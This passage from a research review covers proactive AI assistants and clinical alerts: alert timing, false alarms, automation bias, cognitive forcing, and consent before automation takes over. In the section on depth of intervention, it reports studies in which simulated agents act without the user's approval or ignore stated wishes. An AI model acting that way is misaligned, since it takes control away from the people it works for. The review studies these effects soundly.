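Participants accepted almost four more explanations per block with the well-timed version than with the reversed one, and answered about two more questions correctly. Better timing may have worked largely by getting people to accept more explanations. It also depended on data about how difficult each question was and whether the participant had answered it correctly, which few assistants have. A programming assistant can get similar feedback from failed tests, but an assistant that helps write a report has no set of correct answers to check against.

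All three versions offered help unasked, so the experiment compares good timing with bad timing rather than proactive with passive help. Thirty participants said the system didn't disrupt their work, and 22 favored unrequested offers, while three wanted more control. Some became frustrated waiting for help that never appeared, an early sign that they were relying on the assistant to notice their difficulties.

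### Messages to one person and messages to a team

Liu and colleagues misdescribe three papers in their summary of earlier research. They report that Chen and colleagues and Pu and colleagues each studied 24 developers, but Chen and colleagues studied 65 students and Pu and colleagues had 18 participants. They also credit Imrie, Rauba and van der Schaar (2023), in *Redefining Digital Health Interfaces with Large Language Models*, with a study of 89 patients filling in health forms, but that paper presents an interface that lets clinicians use tools for predicting heart disease.

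The summary also reports 18 users for *ComPeer* (2024), a study of a chatbot for emotional support, but the study had 24. *ComPeer* isolates the effect of initiative better than the programming studies do. The participants were young adults, most of them under considerable stress. Half used a chatbot that could message them first, and the other half used one with the same memory and way of answering that never started a conversation.

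After a week, stress had fallen in both groups, with no significant difference between them. Both groups gave the chatbot an average rating of 4.77 out of 7 for making them feel relieved. Relief rose over the week with the proactive chatbot and fell slightly with the passive one, but these trends are based on only seven daily averages. The unprompted messages therefore had no clear overall benefit, although recipients rated them 5.19 out of 7.

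In an early test, users complained about getting 6.6 unrequested messages a day from the chatbot. The final version sent about 2.4 a day, favored those it classed as important, and sent nothing for three hours if the user hadn't answered. Users gave questions about their own problems an average rating of 5.60 and messages about the chatbot's invented daily life 4.95, but the difference wasn't statistically significant (p = 0.091).

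An office agent often writes to a whole team instead of one person. In *Working with Agentic 'Teammates'*, Google researchers Qadri, Denton and colleagues (2026) observed a persistent, proactive agent that several teams at a large technology company used in their daily work. Its arrival caused breakdowns and renegotiation in the unwritten rules of working together, people's relationships with the agent, and the division of trust and agency between people and AI. The researchers recommend that designers and organizations deliberately preserve human agency in workplaces shared with such agents.

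Unwritten rules are especially hard to handle because the same message can help one colleague and bother another. Suppose an agent tells a channel of ten people that a report is late. The manager may be grateful, the author may be embarrassed, and the other eight have read something they didn't need. Asking the author privately first would have interrupted only one person and let the author decide what to tell the team. A rule that weighs a message's benefit and harm to a single user would miss most of these effects.

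### Do people feel less competent?

Unrequested help can suggest that someone isn't coping, so it might make people feel less competent even when the advice is good. That could make them less willing to use an assistant.

One student in Pu and colleagues' study felt less ownership of the program the more proactive the assistant was, and said that "it feels like the AI is kind of ahead of you". Six of the 18 students worried about relying on the assistant too much and losing control. Another student was "extremely uncomfortable" with the automation because the result didn't feel like their own code, but would still "love to have one of these".

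People who turned down help in the other studies mostly gave different reasons. Chen and colleagues' participants complained about distraction, irrelevant suggestions and an unfamiliar way of working. In Liu and colleagues' interviews, 27 of 32 participants said their decision to accept or decline help was linked to how confident they were in their answer. Many declined when they felt sure, but some still accepted for reassurance. However, people may not recognize or admit that an offer has hurt their pride. A private offer of help with a quiz is also probably less threatening than one that concerns professional skill.

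At work, colleagues may also see who receives help. *The New Social Image* (2026), from the University of Siegen, examines how an AI's competence and initiative affect people's views of themselves and their peers. It uses videos of a fictional team meeting and varies the two qualities separately. In the version low in both, the AI speaks only when the team lead addresses it, and defends a customer questionnaire that could take 30 minutes.

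Separating the two qualities matters because they could have opposite effects. A bad suggestion wastes time but may leave a specialist feeling secure, while a good one that arrives before the specialist has spoken might be both more useful and more threatening. If so, assistants could undermine people's confidence more as their advice improves.

The programming studies so far support concerns about ownership and understanding more strongly than the idea that unrequested help makes people feel incompetent and drives them away. Half of the students in Pu and colleagues' study began to act mainly as reviewers of the AI's code, and several worried that they no longer understood the program well enough to maintain it. These changes matter whether or not the students lost confidence.

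### Short use and early models

Across the programming studies, people could value unrequested help and still find it intrusive, and they welcomed it less when it came at a bad moment. The studies are less informative about the effects of months of use. Pu and colleagues' sessions lasted about 90 minutes, and Chen and colleagues' participants coded for 40 minutes, which is too short for the novelty to wear off.

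Kuo and colleagues' field study lasted longer, and the rates at which developers opened suggestions stayed fairly stable over the five days. But the number of active machines fell from 18 to 8. If developers who disliked the suggestions were more likely to drop out, the rates could have stayed stable even as the feature became less popular overall. The participants also came from JetBrains' research panel and already used its AI tools, so they were probably more receptive than most developers.

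These studies also used old models. Pu and colleagues used a June 2023 version of GPT-4, Chen and colleagues used GPT-4o, and Liu and colleagues used Llama 2, a small model whose answers some participants found too long. Current models should make fewer irrelevant suggestions, which would make unasked help more useful, but they won't necessarily interrupt less. They can also write much more code at a time, which could make it harder for programmers to understand the code they have accepted.

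Neither student experiment reported a standard trust or workload score, so their findings on disruption and preference are only indirect evidence about trust and workload. Trust ratings would be more informative if they separated the effect of an assistant's mistakes from the effect of its unwelcome initiative. *Foundations of Proactive Agents* (2026) describes a study design that does this, in which participants read four simulated week-long records of an agent doing chores such as scheduling deliveries, and rate their trust in it on days 2, 4 and 7.

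In the first of four records, the agent always respects the user's stated wishes about when to act. In the second, it keeps making suggestions although the user has told it to go ahead, and in the third, it acts although the user wanted to approve each step. The fourth mixes good and bad behavior. The agent completes every task correctly in all four, so wrong results can't explain a difference in trust. But reading about an interruption is much easier than being interrupted, so the comparison would be more convincing with people who had used the agent for a week.

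## Why is unrequested advice ignored, or followed too readily?

Users can ignore an assistant's good advice or follow its bad advice, and efforts to prevent one mistake can make the other more common. If an assistant gives many needless warnings, users learn to dismiss its warnings. If its advice is nearly always right, they have little reason to check it and may follow it when it is wrong.

### How an accurate detector can produce mostly unwanted prompts

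Most of an assistant's prompts can be unwanted even when its software seems fairly accurate. Suppose a user needs help at 5 percent of moments, and the software catches 90 percent of these needs but also gives false alarms at 10 percent of the moments when the user needs nothing. The user then wants only 32 percent of the prompts.

The reason is that needs are rare. Out of 1,000 moments, the user needs help at 50, and the software catches 45 of them. At the other 950 moments, it prompts 95 times for nothing. That makes 140 prompts, of which 45 are useful. If p is the share of moments when the user needs help, h is the share of needs the software catches, and f is its false alarm rate, then:

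Share of prompts the user wants = p × h / (p × h + (1 − p) × f)

A stricter version catches only 70 percent of needs but gives false alarms at only 2 percent of other moments:

| In 1,000 moments | Sensitive version | Strict version |
|---|---|---|
| Needs caught, out of 50 | 45 | 35 |
| Needs missed | 5 | 15 |
| Needless prompts | 95 | 19 |
| Share of prompts the user wants | 32% | 65% |
| Share of silent moments when the user needs nothing | 99.4% | 98.4% |

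The lower false alarm rate accounts for the improvement. If the sensitive version caught every need but still gave false alarms at 10 percent of other moments, the user would want only 34 percent of its prompts. Halving its false alarms would raise the figure to 49 percent. The problem gets worse when the user needs help less often. If the user needed help at 1 percent of moments, only 8 percent of the sensitive version's prompts would be useful.

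The sensitive version catches ten more needs but also produces 76 more needless prompts. Whether that is worthwhile depends on the benefits and harms in Horvitz's rule and on how users react. Suppose users act on 90 percent of the strict version's correct prompts, but on only 60 percent of the sensitive version's because they have got used to dismissing its prompts. They would then act on about 32 correct prompts from the strict version and 27 from the sensitive one, so the sensitive version would meet fewer needs despite detecting more.

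### What false alarms and misses do to users

Joachim Meyer argued in 2004 that a rational user would treat complying with a warning and relying on silence as separate decisions. Compliance should depend on how often warnings are correct, and reliance on how often nothing is wrong when the system is silent.

On this view, false alarms lower compliance and misses lower reliance. A grid operator who has received several needless overload warnings checks the next one before acting on it, or ignores it. An operator who knows that the assistant has missed overloads keeps watching the line loads, which takes attention from other work.

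Dixon, Wickens and McCarley (2006), in *On The Independence of Compliance and Reliance*, found that real users don't separate the two so neatly. They gave 32 students two tasks at once. The students used a joystick to keep a drifting target in place, and pressed a key whenever a hard-to-read gauge left its safe range. This happened in 40 of the 80 trials. One group had no help with the gauge, and the other three had a spoken alert:

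- **Perfect:** It announced all 40 failures and gave no false alarms.
- **Prone to false alarms:** It announced all 40 failures but also gave 32 false alarms.
- **Prone to misses:** It gave no false alarms but announced only 8 of the 40 failures.

The researchers told students which kind of error to expect. After a correct alert, students took 0.41 seconds to respond with the perfect aid and 0.37 seconds with the one prone to misses, so misses didn't reduce compliance. With the aid prone to false alarms, they took 1.69 seconds. Students with no aid took 0.91 seconds in the corresponding trials, so false alarms made students slower to respond than having no aid.

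The aid prone to false alarms never missed a failure, so its users could safely ignore the gauge until it gave an alert. More surprisingly, they followed the target significantly less well than users of the perfect aid even when it gave no alert, presumably because they kept looking at the gauge. False alarms had lowered their reliance on the aid as well as their compliance with its alerts.

Dixon and colleagues suggest that false alarms are easier to notice than misses and may damage trust in the aid as a whole. But the aid prone to false alarms alerted users in 72 trials, compared with 8 for the one prone to misses, so the interruptions may have worn its users down. The evidence is also fairly limited, with eight students per group.

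Wiczorek, Meyer and Guenzler removed some of these differences in *On the Relation Between Reliance and Compliance*. In their experiment, 60 students looked for the digit 3 in blurred images. Before each image, a red cue indicated that the digit was there or a green cue that it wasn't. The students learned after each answer whether they had been right, so misses were about as noticeable as false alarms.

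In one part of the experiment, green cues were right 90 percent of the time for all students, while red cues were right 75 percent of the time for some and 95 percent for others. Students with the less accurate red cues gave the green cues no measurable weight. In the other part, the accuracy of the green cues had no significant effect on how students responded to red ones. Wiczorek and colleagues suggest that people may be more afraid of missing something than of raising a false alarm, so any doubt about the system makes them check for themselves.

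If this holds outside the laboratory, needless prompts do harm beyond the time spent dismissing them. A proactive assistant is appealing largely because its user can stop watching for problems. An operator who gets too many false warnings will dismiss some correct ones and keep watching every line, so the assistant saves little monitoring work.

The size of the effect probably varies considerably between settings. *Can unreliable auditory hazard warnings help the driver?* cites simulator studies in which drivers complied with collision warnings about equally often despite different false alarm rates. In the paper's second experiment, participants ignored both reliable and unreliable cues.

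People may also ignore advice because they trust their own judgment more. *Effects of Trust, Self-Confidence, and Feedback on the Use of Decision Automation* describes the hypothesis that people follow an alarm system when they trust it more than themselves. It reports that most studies find people use such systems too little, so the person and system together do worse than the system would alone. This also happened in the experiment with blurred images, where students would have done better if they had always followed the cues.

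### Why clinicians override alerts

Hospitals have decades of experience with unrequested advice. When a doctor orders a drug, clinical decision support software may display a warning about an allergy or a dangerous combination. The doctor can change the order or override the warning.

*Learning from Disagreement* (2026) reports that clinicians override 49 to 96 percent of drug safety alerts, or 46 to 96 percent in more recent reviews. *Identifying false-positive drug allergy alerts based on drug tolerance assertions* describes how frequent false alarms can make overriding a habit, so that clinicians also overlook alerts that could prevent harm. In medicine, this form of lower compliance is called alert fatigue.

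*Physicians' Perspectives on Prescription Alerts* reports a survey in which 76 percent of physicians found alerts helpful, but 81 percent felt overwhelmed by their number and 55 percent admitted dismissing some without reading them. The researchers then removed two types of alert, which accounted for about 13,000 messages a month, and found no significant change in what physicians prescribed, so those alerts had probably been doing little good. The result doesn't show that physicians began to read the remaining alerts more carefully.

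A high override rate doesn't prove that clinicians are careless. *Hospital Digital Transformation, Nursing Data Burden, and Leadership and Governance Capacity* notes that an override may be a response to a duplicate message or a known exception, or a justified clinical decision. A doctor who knows that a patient has taken a drug safely for years is right to dismiss an allergy warning about it.

A low override rate doesn't prove that alerts are good either. *Assessment of Unintentional Duplicate Orders by Emergency Department Clinicians* describes a hospital system that made physicians telephone the laboratory to repeat certain tests. Physicians overrode only 3 percent of its alerts. The alerts may have been excellent, but physicians may also have given up on some tests they wanted because calling took too long. The reported savings of $183,586 over two years did not account for the time physicians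 spent on the phone.

In *Qualitative Study of Inpatient Hospital Medicine Interruptive Alerts and Clinical Decision Support*, administrators considered an alert successful if it worked as designed and helped the hospital comply with regulations, while clinicians wanted alerts that changed treatment and improved patients' outcomes. A hospital could therefore keep an alert that nearly everyone overrides because it meets the administrators' standard.

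### A pop-up compared with an icon

An alternative is to put the information on the screen and let clinicians look at it when they want to. *Risk Model–Guided Clinical Decision Support for Suicide Screening* (Walsh, Ripperger and colleagues, 2025) tested this in a randomized trial at neurology clinics of Vanderbilt University Medical Center. When a patient checked in, a statistical model estimated the patient's risk of attempting suicide within 30 days. If the risk was at least 2 percent, the software randomly chose one of two ways to suggest that the clinician assess the patient in person.

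In the passive version, a panel summarizing the patient's data showed the words "elevated suicide risk score", and pointing at them opened the full message. In the other version, the message also popped up automatically. The trial therefore kept the prediction and advice the same and varied mainly whether the software interrupted.

| | Pop-up and icon | Icon only |
|---|---|---|
| Visits | 289 | 307 |
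| Clinician decided to screen the patient | 121 (42%) | 12 (4%) |
| Patient's record contained an assessment | 63 (22%) | 11 (4%) |

Clinicians decided to screen about 11 times as often with the pop-up as with the icon. Walsh and colleagues describe the rate as 18 times higher, but that figure is an odds ratio, which exaggerates the difference when events are common. The icon did no better than having no software, since in the previous year, without it, clinicians had documented an assessment in 8 percent of visits by patients with similar predicted risk.

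The best argument against making all alerts passive is that users may miss them. Walsh and colleagues cite a study in which clinicians preferred passive displays but acknowledged that they might not see or use them. A passive display can draw few complaints and no overrides because nobody looks at it.

However, clinicians who decided to screen after a pop-up documented an assessment in only 52 percent of cases, compared with 11 out of 12 with the icon. Some may have clicked the button just to close the window, or carried out an assessment without recording it. Clinicians who chose to open the message from the icon may also have been more committed to acting on it.

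The trial also couldn't test alert fatigue properly, because its 71 clinicians saw only 289 pop-ups in six months, or about four each. *Integrating clinical decision support systems, nursing vigilance, and physician prescribing patterns* cites a British study in which nurses who received more than 20 alerts per shift reported less vigilance and more overrides than nurses who received fewer than ten. The trial's pop-ups might therefore not work if clinicians saw 20 a day.

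It is also unclear whether the extra screening helped patients. The records showed no suicide attempts or episodes of suicidal thoughts within 30 days in either group. If the model's average estimate of just over 3 percent were accurate, about 19 of the 561 patients would have attempted suicide. The model may have overestimated the risk in these clinics, or patients may have gone to other hospitals. A conversation about suicide can still be worthwhile for a patient who never makes an attempt, so a prompt isn't necessarily a false alarm just because no attempt follows.

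### Can AI filter the alerts?

If false alarms are the main problem, better software should help. *Outlier detection for patient monitoring and alerting* (2026) tested alerts based on how unusual a case was. Alerts for weak outliers were right 25 percent of the time, and alerts for stronger outliers were right up to 66 percent of the time. The paper compares these figures favorably with override rates for drug alerts, assuming that overrides approximate false alarms. That assumption is doubtful because clinicians also override correct alerts.

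Results look more impressive at Sheba Medical Center in Israel, which used MedAware, a machine-learning system that looks for medication errors. According to *Partnerships to advance patient safety and address preventable harm*, MedAware generated nearly 100 times fewer alerts than the hospital's older, rule-based system. MedAware's alerts were five times more clinically relevant and caused over eight times as many prescribing changes.

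The last figure almost certainly means changes per alert. The total number of changes could have risen eightfold with a hundredth of the alerts only if fewer than one in 800 of the old alerts had led to a change. If the figure is per alert, the total fell by about 92 percent. For example, if the old system gave 10,000 alerts and 1 percent of them led to a prescription change, there were 100 changes. The new system would give 100 alerts, leading to about eight changes. Whether patients are safer depends on how many of the 92 lost changes mattered.

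Software that produces fewer alerts may still find problems that the old system missed. *Partnerships to advance patient safety and address preventable harm* also describes a study at two Boston medical centers, where the existing system would not have produced 68 percent of MedAware's 10,668 alerts. Reviewers judged about 80 percent of a sample to be clinically valid. This is good evidence that the alerts were accurate, but weaker evidence that clinicians would act on them.

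Another approach is for the software to learn from each prescriber's responses and suppress the alerts that person would probably override. *Integrating clinical decision support systems, nursing vigilance, and physician prescribing patterns* finds that this has proved feasible only in single-site studies. If a tired doctor habitually dismisses warnings unread, the software may also learn to hide the correct ones. The override rate would fall, but the doctor would lose warnings that might have prevented harm. To avoid this, developers need some independent judgment of which overrides were right.

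### Automation bias

People follow advice too readily when it is usually right. Automation bias is the tendency to accept what a system indicates instead of looking for and weighing the evidence oneself. It can lead to errors of commission (too much compliance), in which people follow wrong advice, and errors of omission (too much reliance), in which they miss a problem because the system didn't point it out.

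Checking less is often sensible. The sensitive detector in the earlier example is silent at 860 moments and misses a need at five of them. A user who checked every silent moment would find one problem per 172 checks, and most people would soon stop. Checking less causes harm when a missed problem is a second overloaded line.

*Automation-Induced Complacency Potential* reports that both experts and novices monitor automation too little. In one experiment it cites, people noticed more failures when the automation was less reliable, but they still noticed fewer than people doing the task by hand. So making a system visibly imperfect doesn't make people as attentive as they would be without it.

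A prominent cue can also draw attention away from everything else. *The optimal use of computer aided detection to find low prevalence cancers* describes experiments in which software marked suspicious areas on medical images. When the marks appeared automatically, participants missed far fewer cancers inside a marked area, but they relied too much on the marks. They also raised more false alarms when the software marked the wrong place than when they had no marks.

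### Getting people to think before they see the advice

Many designers hoped that explanations would help users recognize wrong advice. By 2021, several studies had found that people often took an explanation as a general sign of competence instead of examining it. Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos (2021), in *To Trust or to Think*, tried "cognitive forcing", which interrupts quick judgments so that people think more carefully.

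The 199 participants, recruited online, looked at pictures of meals. They had to pick the ingredient with the most carbohydrates and replace it with one that tasted similar but had fewer. A simulated AI suggested replacements and explained them. It identified the right ingredient in 75 percent of meals and was wrong in the rest.

Two designs showed the advice immediately, one of them with a notice when the AI was uncertain. Three others used cognitive forcing. One made participants click a button to see the advice, another made them give their own answer first, and the third made them wait 30 seconds. A sixth design had no AI. The table shows how well participants picked the ingredient to remove.

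| | No AI | Advice at once | Cognitive forcing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right choice, all meals | 42% | 56% | 57% |
| Right choice when the AI was wrong | 49% | 8% | 27% |
| Followed the AI when it was wrong | – | 64% | 48% |

Cognitive forcing significantly reduced how often people followed wrong advice, but on meals where the advice was wrong, they still did much worse than people without AI. It also didn't improve their overall results. Judging from the figures, it made people about five percentage points less likely to choose correctly when the AI was right, which canceled out most of the gain. Cognitive forcing seems to have made participants more skeptical in general as well as better at telling good advice from bad.

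The three forcing designs didn't differ significantly, so the experiment supports delaying advice, but not specifically waiting until the user asks. Buçinca and colleagues included advice on request for a separate reason, that unsolicited advice can provoke resistance when it contradicts what a person already thinks. The same unrequested suggestion may therefore be too persuasive for someone with no opinion and irritating for someone who already has one.

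People liked cognitive forcing less, though the evidence for this is weaker than the paper's summary suggests. Average ratings with and without forcing were 3.72 and 3.91 out of 5 for trust, and 3.62 and 3.78 for willingness to use the system often. Neither difference was statistically significant, but participants found the forcing designs significantly more complex. The drop in trust and liking was significant only among people who enjoy effortful thinking, who also gained the most from the designs. Across participants, those who trusted the AI more did worse when it was wrong.

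The experiments on cancer images offer some support for letting people form their own view first. Participants missed 32 percent of cancers when they had to request the software's marks, and 21 percent in a "confirm" mode, in which they used the marks to check their own search. The confirm mode also led to fewer misses than automatic marks. The 32 and 21 percent figures come from separate experiments, so the participants may have differed. But the difference fits the result with the suicide-risk icon, since people may not ask for help when they have overlooked something.

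A proactive assistant must warn the operator immediately about an overload they haven't noticed, but if there is time, it could withhold its remedy until the operator has thought of one. This adds friction, however, and *An Experimental Comparison of Cognitive Forcing Functions for Execution Plans* (2026) warns that too much friction can increase mental load and worsen performance, which would be a serious drawback in a control room.

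### Finished work that its makers didn't understand

Current agents produce whole pieces of work, which are much harder to check than a suggested ingredient. Ma, Koedinger and colleagues (2026) studied this in *Impact of Expertise and Trust on AI-assisted Work* with 20 professionals at a large technology company, five each from design, product management, software engineering and data science. Participants had 30 minutes to build a model that predicted which employees would leave a company, using a coding agent that ran on Claude Sonnet 4.6.

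The data didn't record who had left, as the instructions noted, so participants had to construct a substitute, such as a sudden drop in activity. Left to itself, the agent built the substitute from the same variables it then used to make predictions, which is circular. If leavers are defined as people who send few emails, a model that predicts leaving from the number of emails will score very well but provide no information about who actually leaves.

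Ma and colleagues rated how involved each participant was in the work. Participants who were more involved tended to produce less complete results (a correlation of −0.59) but understand them better (0.73). One designer sent the agent only two prompts, the second asking whether its work met the requirements. The result was 100 percent complete, but the designer could answer none of the questions about how it worked. One data scientist finished only 12.5 percent but understood all of it.

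The study's summary also reports that people who delegated more were more likely to produce invalid solutions, but the evidence for this is weaker. Sessions that ended mainly in a finished product averaged 52 percent for validity, compared with 62 percent for those that ended mainly in understanding. When the researchers divided participants by how well they understood their work, the difference in validity wasn't significant. They describe their findings as hypotheses for larger studies to test.

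The most worrying result is that of the 15 participants who got as far as building a model, 11 built one that relied on circular reasoning, and none of the 11 noticed, although four of them were experts in data analysis. Participants who trusted AI more at the start were more confident in their work at the end (a correlation of 0.68), but their work was no more complete or valid.

Automation bias may be only part of the explanation. Participants also reviewed a flawed analysis without AI help, and none noticed that its text omitted a result of practically zero. People may be bad at checking a written claim against the numbers behind it. If so, agents make the problem worse mainly by producing more claims to check.

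The agent in this study also worked only on request. People can become over-reliant on advice they asked for, so making an assistant passive won't prevent over-reliance. A proactive agent could make it worse by delivering finished work that its user hadn't begun to think about.

### Evidence for and against several options

An assistant can also present alternatives instead of a single answer. GridOptions, which follows an approach called Evaluative AI, shows grid operators several plans with the case for and against each. If a line will overload tomorrow afternoon, one plan might remove the overload with a single switch but leave a neighboring line at 97 percent of its limit. Another might need three switches but keep every line below 85 percent.

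Showing more than one plan could help with both failures. An operator who sees only the first plan has to accept or reject it, and may accept it without thinking about the neighboring line. With both plans on the screen, the operator has to compare them and can see the weakness of the first. An operator who dislikes one plan can also choose another and still benefit from the tool.

Leyli-abadi and colleagues write that this approach reduces both over-reliance and under-reliance, but they give no measurements. The evaluation by Viebahn and colleagues doesn't provide these measurements either, since it included neither bad plans nor a version that gave a single answer.

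Offering several options may not be enough. The plans might all depend on the same forecast, and they could all fail if it is wrong about tomorrow's wind. An operator in a hurry could also take the first plan on the list, which would be much like accepting a single recommendation. The same software produces each plan and the arguments against it, so the arguments may leave out whatever the software has overlooked.

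Comparing plans also takes time and attention. Koster (2025) notes in *Advancing Power Grid Decision-Making* that tools such as GridOptions communicate only from the software to the operator. Unless an operator can tell the software that a switch is out of service for repairs, it might keep proposing plans that use that switch.

Offering several plans with arguments probably suits decisions about the next day better than an overload 20 minutes away. Researchers could test whether it reduces over-reliance by giving some operators one recommended plan and others three plans with arguments, with the software's top-ranked plan being a bad one in a few scenarios. The top-ranked plan should be right in other scenarios, because operators who reject every plan would also avoid the bad ones.

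## Which design choices change the balance?

Designers can change how an assistant affects its users without improving its advice. They can choose who adjusts the level of help, what the assistant displays, how much it does without permission and how it interrupts. Experiments support some of these choices much better than others.

### Who changes the level of help

Johnson's meta-analysis pooled adaptive and adaptable automation, but Sauer and colleagues compared the two directly in 2012. They trained 36 people for three hours on a simulation of a highly automated industrial process, then tested them for four hours, with loud noise for part of the time to create stress. Each person used one of three versions:

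- **Adaptable:** The participant changed the level of automation.
- **Event-based:** The system changed it when particular events occurred.
- **Performance-based:** The system changed it according to how well the participant was doing.

No version clearly led to better performance. People with adaptable automation managed the process more actively and reported more self-confidence than people with either adaptive version. Those with performance-based automation reported more workload, fatigue and anxiety than the other two groups.

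Users may take help that arrives after a mistake as a sign that they are doing badly. They are also already behind at that point, and then must work out what the system has taken over. But performance-based help doesn't have to increase workload. In the quiz experiment by Liu and colleagues, the system offered help sooner after a wrong answer, and participants reported less effort than with badly timed help. They could decline each offer, which may be why the offers bothered them less than an automatic change.

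With about 12 people per group, Sauer and colleagues could reliably detect only very large differences between two groups, of roughly 1.2 standard deviations. Their result on performance therefore doesn't show that the three versions work equally well.

Two larger online experiments support letting users choose how much the automation helps them. Rieth, Onnasch and Hagemann tested 93 novices and 126 air traffic controllers. Some participants had automation that only provided information, some had automation that also supported decisions, and others could switch between the two. Being able to switch could increase people's sense of autonomy without harming performance or raising workload, even though they rarely switched.

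People therefore seem to value having the option to change the assistant's level even if they seldom use it. This weakens the objection that adaptable automation burdens busy users, but it makes the initial setting important, because a grid operator who never changes the level will work through a storm with the one the designer chose.

### Asking before taking over

Vogl, Atchley and colleagues (2025), in *Designing Adaptive Automation for Aviation*, tested two choices at once: whether automation needs the user's consent, and whether it displays how it makes decisions. Their 24 Army aviators averaged about 2,590 flight hours. Each completed four ten-minute sessions with the four tasks that Ranes and colleagues had used at the same laboratory.

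Software estimated workload from the combination of tasks in progress. When the estimate crossed an upper limit, it selected a task to automate. In the "voluntary" sessions, the switch for that task turned red to suggest automation, and the aviator decided whether to use it. In the "forced" sessions, the automation came on by itself, and the aviator couldn't refuse or undo the change. When the estimate fell below a lower limit, the software suggested or forced a return to manual control in the same way.

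In two of the sessions, a panel showed the estimated workload and the limits, and let aviators partly adjust how the automation made its decisions. The panel was hidden in the other two. The researchers measured situation awareness by freezing the simulation and asking questions about it.

| Average | Hidden, forced | Hidden, voluntary | Shown, forced | Shown, voluntary |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| NASA-TLX workload, out of 100 | 61.1 | 61.8 | 62.2 | 59.9 |
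| Understanding the situation, from 0 to 1 | 0.70 | 0.85 | 0.57 | 0.82 |
| Predicting what comes next, from 0 to 1 | 0.21 | 0.36 | 0.72 | 0.54 |
| Multitasking efficiency (higher is better) | 0.62 | 0.64 | 0.76 | 0.83 |
| Trust in the system's performance, from 1 to 7 | 3.9 | 4.1 | 4.0 | 4.2 |
| Viewing time spent on the fuel task while automated | 18% | 12% | 33% | 14% |

Aviators understood the situation better with voluntary handovers, averaging 0.84 compared with 0.64 for forced ones. Some of this gain may come from aviators remembering their own choices, since one question asked which tasks had been automated in the previous round. That knowledge is still useful, because operators need to know what software is doing to supervise it properly. However, aviators did slightly worse on questions about the current state of the tasks, averaging 0.56 with voluntary handovers and 0.64 with forced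 ones.

Vogl and colleagues conclude that voluntary handovers increase trust, based mainly on where aviators looked, since the trust questionnaire showed no significant difference. Aviators spent about 13 percent of their viewing time on the automated fuel task with voluntary handovers and 26 percent with forced ones. They may have trusted the automation more when they had switched it on themselves. The difference could also arise if the forced version automated the fuel task for longer, giving aviators more time to look at it while it was automated. The automation's target score was only 80 to 85 percent, so watching it less wasn't necessarily wise.

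Asking for consent gives the user an extra decision, which could increase workload. In the experiment, however, neither NASA-TLX scores nor the workload ratings that aviators gave every 30 seconds differed significantly between voluntary and forced handovers. The sessions were short, though, and a pilot might find repeated suggestions more tiring over several hours.

The assistant took the initiative in both versions, which differed in how much authority it had. The results support having it ask before taking over a task, but they don't show whether aviators would have done better if it had waited for them to ask for help.

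### How much to display

The Army report's summary recommends hiding the panel by default. Vogl and colleagues report that displaying the panel increased workload and interfered with multitasking, while hiding it helped aviators predict what would happen next.

Most of the averages in the report, however, were better with the panel. Aviators scored 0.63 on prediction with the panel and 0.29 without it, and their multitasking efficiency was 0.80 with it and 0.63 without it. They also scored about two points higher out of 100 on the monitoring task with the panel. A higher monitoring score means faster responses, according to the formula in *The United States Army Aeromedical Research Laboratory Multi-Attribute Task Battery* (Vogl, McCurry and colleagues, 2024). Only understanding was better without the panel, at 0.78 compared with 0.70.

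Multitasking and monitoring were also the only two workload measures on which the panel made a significant difference. The conclusion that the panel increased workload therefore depends on results that seem to show an improvement. A likely explanation is that the scores were read backwards, which is easy to do because the statistical method combines ten measures into new scores with no natural high or low end. Alternatively, the averages may be wrong. Either way, the experiment isn't good evidence for hiding information from users.

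The result isn't clear evidence for showing information, because the panel also gave aviators some control over the automation. A fairer test would add the display without the control.

*Human-AI Teaming* (Van Droogenbroeck, Rankova and colleagues, 2025) describes three levels of transparency: what the system is doing, why, and what it predicts will happen and with how much certainty. It cites two experiments that compared these levels and found that more transparency didn't necessarily improve outcomes. A grid assistant could start with the first level, such as a label on every switch it has moved, and offer the rest on request. The controllers who advised CODA's designers asked for much the same thing.

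### How far to go without permission

*Foundations of Proactive Agents* distinguishes three depths of intervention. An agent can prepare material without presenting it, suggest something for the user to review, or carry out a task without further confirmation. Thirty people, mostly students, read the paper's simulated records and rated their trust from 1 to 5. In these records, agents always did the task correctly but sometimes ignored the user's wishes about approval.

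Trust fell by an average of 1.86 points when an agent that had respected those wishes ignored them, but rose by 1.27 points when an agent started respecting them after a lapse. In a record with one lapse in the middle, trust started at 4.43 and ended at 3.43, even though participants rated the agent's final action as highly appropriate (4.71).

Participants lost trust in agents that asked too often, as well as in agents that acted without approval. One participant wrote of an agent with permission to act, "I stopped trusting it after it asked the user again twice". The study therefore doesn't show that suggesting is always safer than acting. The agents also disobeyed explicit instructions, sometimes repeatedly, so the drop in trust might be smaller if an agent misjudged an unstated preference.

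Participants also chose between an agent that followed the user's wishes but left out some content and one that ignored those wishes but produced complete work. When the user wanted to approve each action, 68 percent of choices favored the agent that followed the user's wishes. When the user had delegated the task, only 15 percent did. People seem to object more to an agent that acts without permission than to one that asks unnecessary questions.

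But part of this difference may come from how easily users could fix mistakes. When the obedient agent asked first, the user could still add what was missing, whereas under delegated authority the agent had already carried out incomplete work. An experiment could separate the two explanations by making every action equally easy to undo.

Current agents often choose the wrong depth. *Foundations of Proactive Agents* reports simulations with nine language models. The best overall, Claude Opus 5, matched the user's preferred depth only 52 percent of the time, yet language models that served as judges gave it high trust ratings. Developers who rely on such judges could therefore miss a problem that bothers users a great deal.

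An agent can also do the work now and deliver it later. Participants would have accepted help in 27 percent of cases when it competed with their current task for computing power or a usage allowance. Acceptance rose by 68 percentage points when the agent did the same work overnight. Even when immediate help would have taken only ten minutes to review and caused no other conflict, participants preferred overnight help 64 percent of the time. One participant who disagreed pointed out that a sleeping user can't correct an agent that goes off course. These choices were hypothetical, so people might feel differently after finding a night's worth of flawed work in the morning.

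### Four ways to interrupt

Some help can't wait until morning. McFarlane (2002), in *Comparison of Four Primary Methods for Coordinating the Interruption of People*, tested four ways to deliver it:

- **Immediate:** The system interrupts at once and insists that the user respond.
- **Negotiated:** It announces that it has something to say, and the user decides when or whether to deal with it.
- **Mediated:** Another program decides when the message may reach the user.
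- **Scheduled:** Messages arrive only at set times, such as every 15 minutes.

In one study, 36 participants played a computer game while a matching task interrupted them. Letting participants choose when to handle the interruption (negotiation) worked best overall, but interrupting them immediately was better when even a small delay mattered.

Immediate interruptions make it harder to resume the original task. McFarlane describes an airline crew in Detroit that stopped its preflight checklist to talk to air traffic control and never finished the checklist. The crew took off without setting the wing flaps correctly, and the plane crashed. A system that negotiates, by announcing an interruption and letting the user choose when to take it, might let the user finish a step first, but responding to the announcement also takes some effort.

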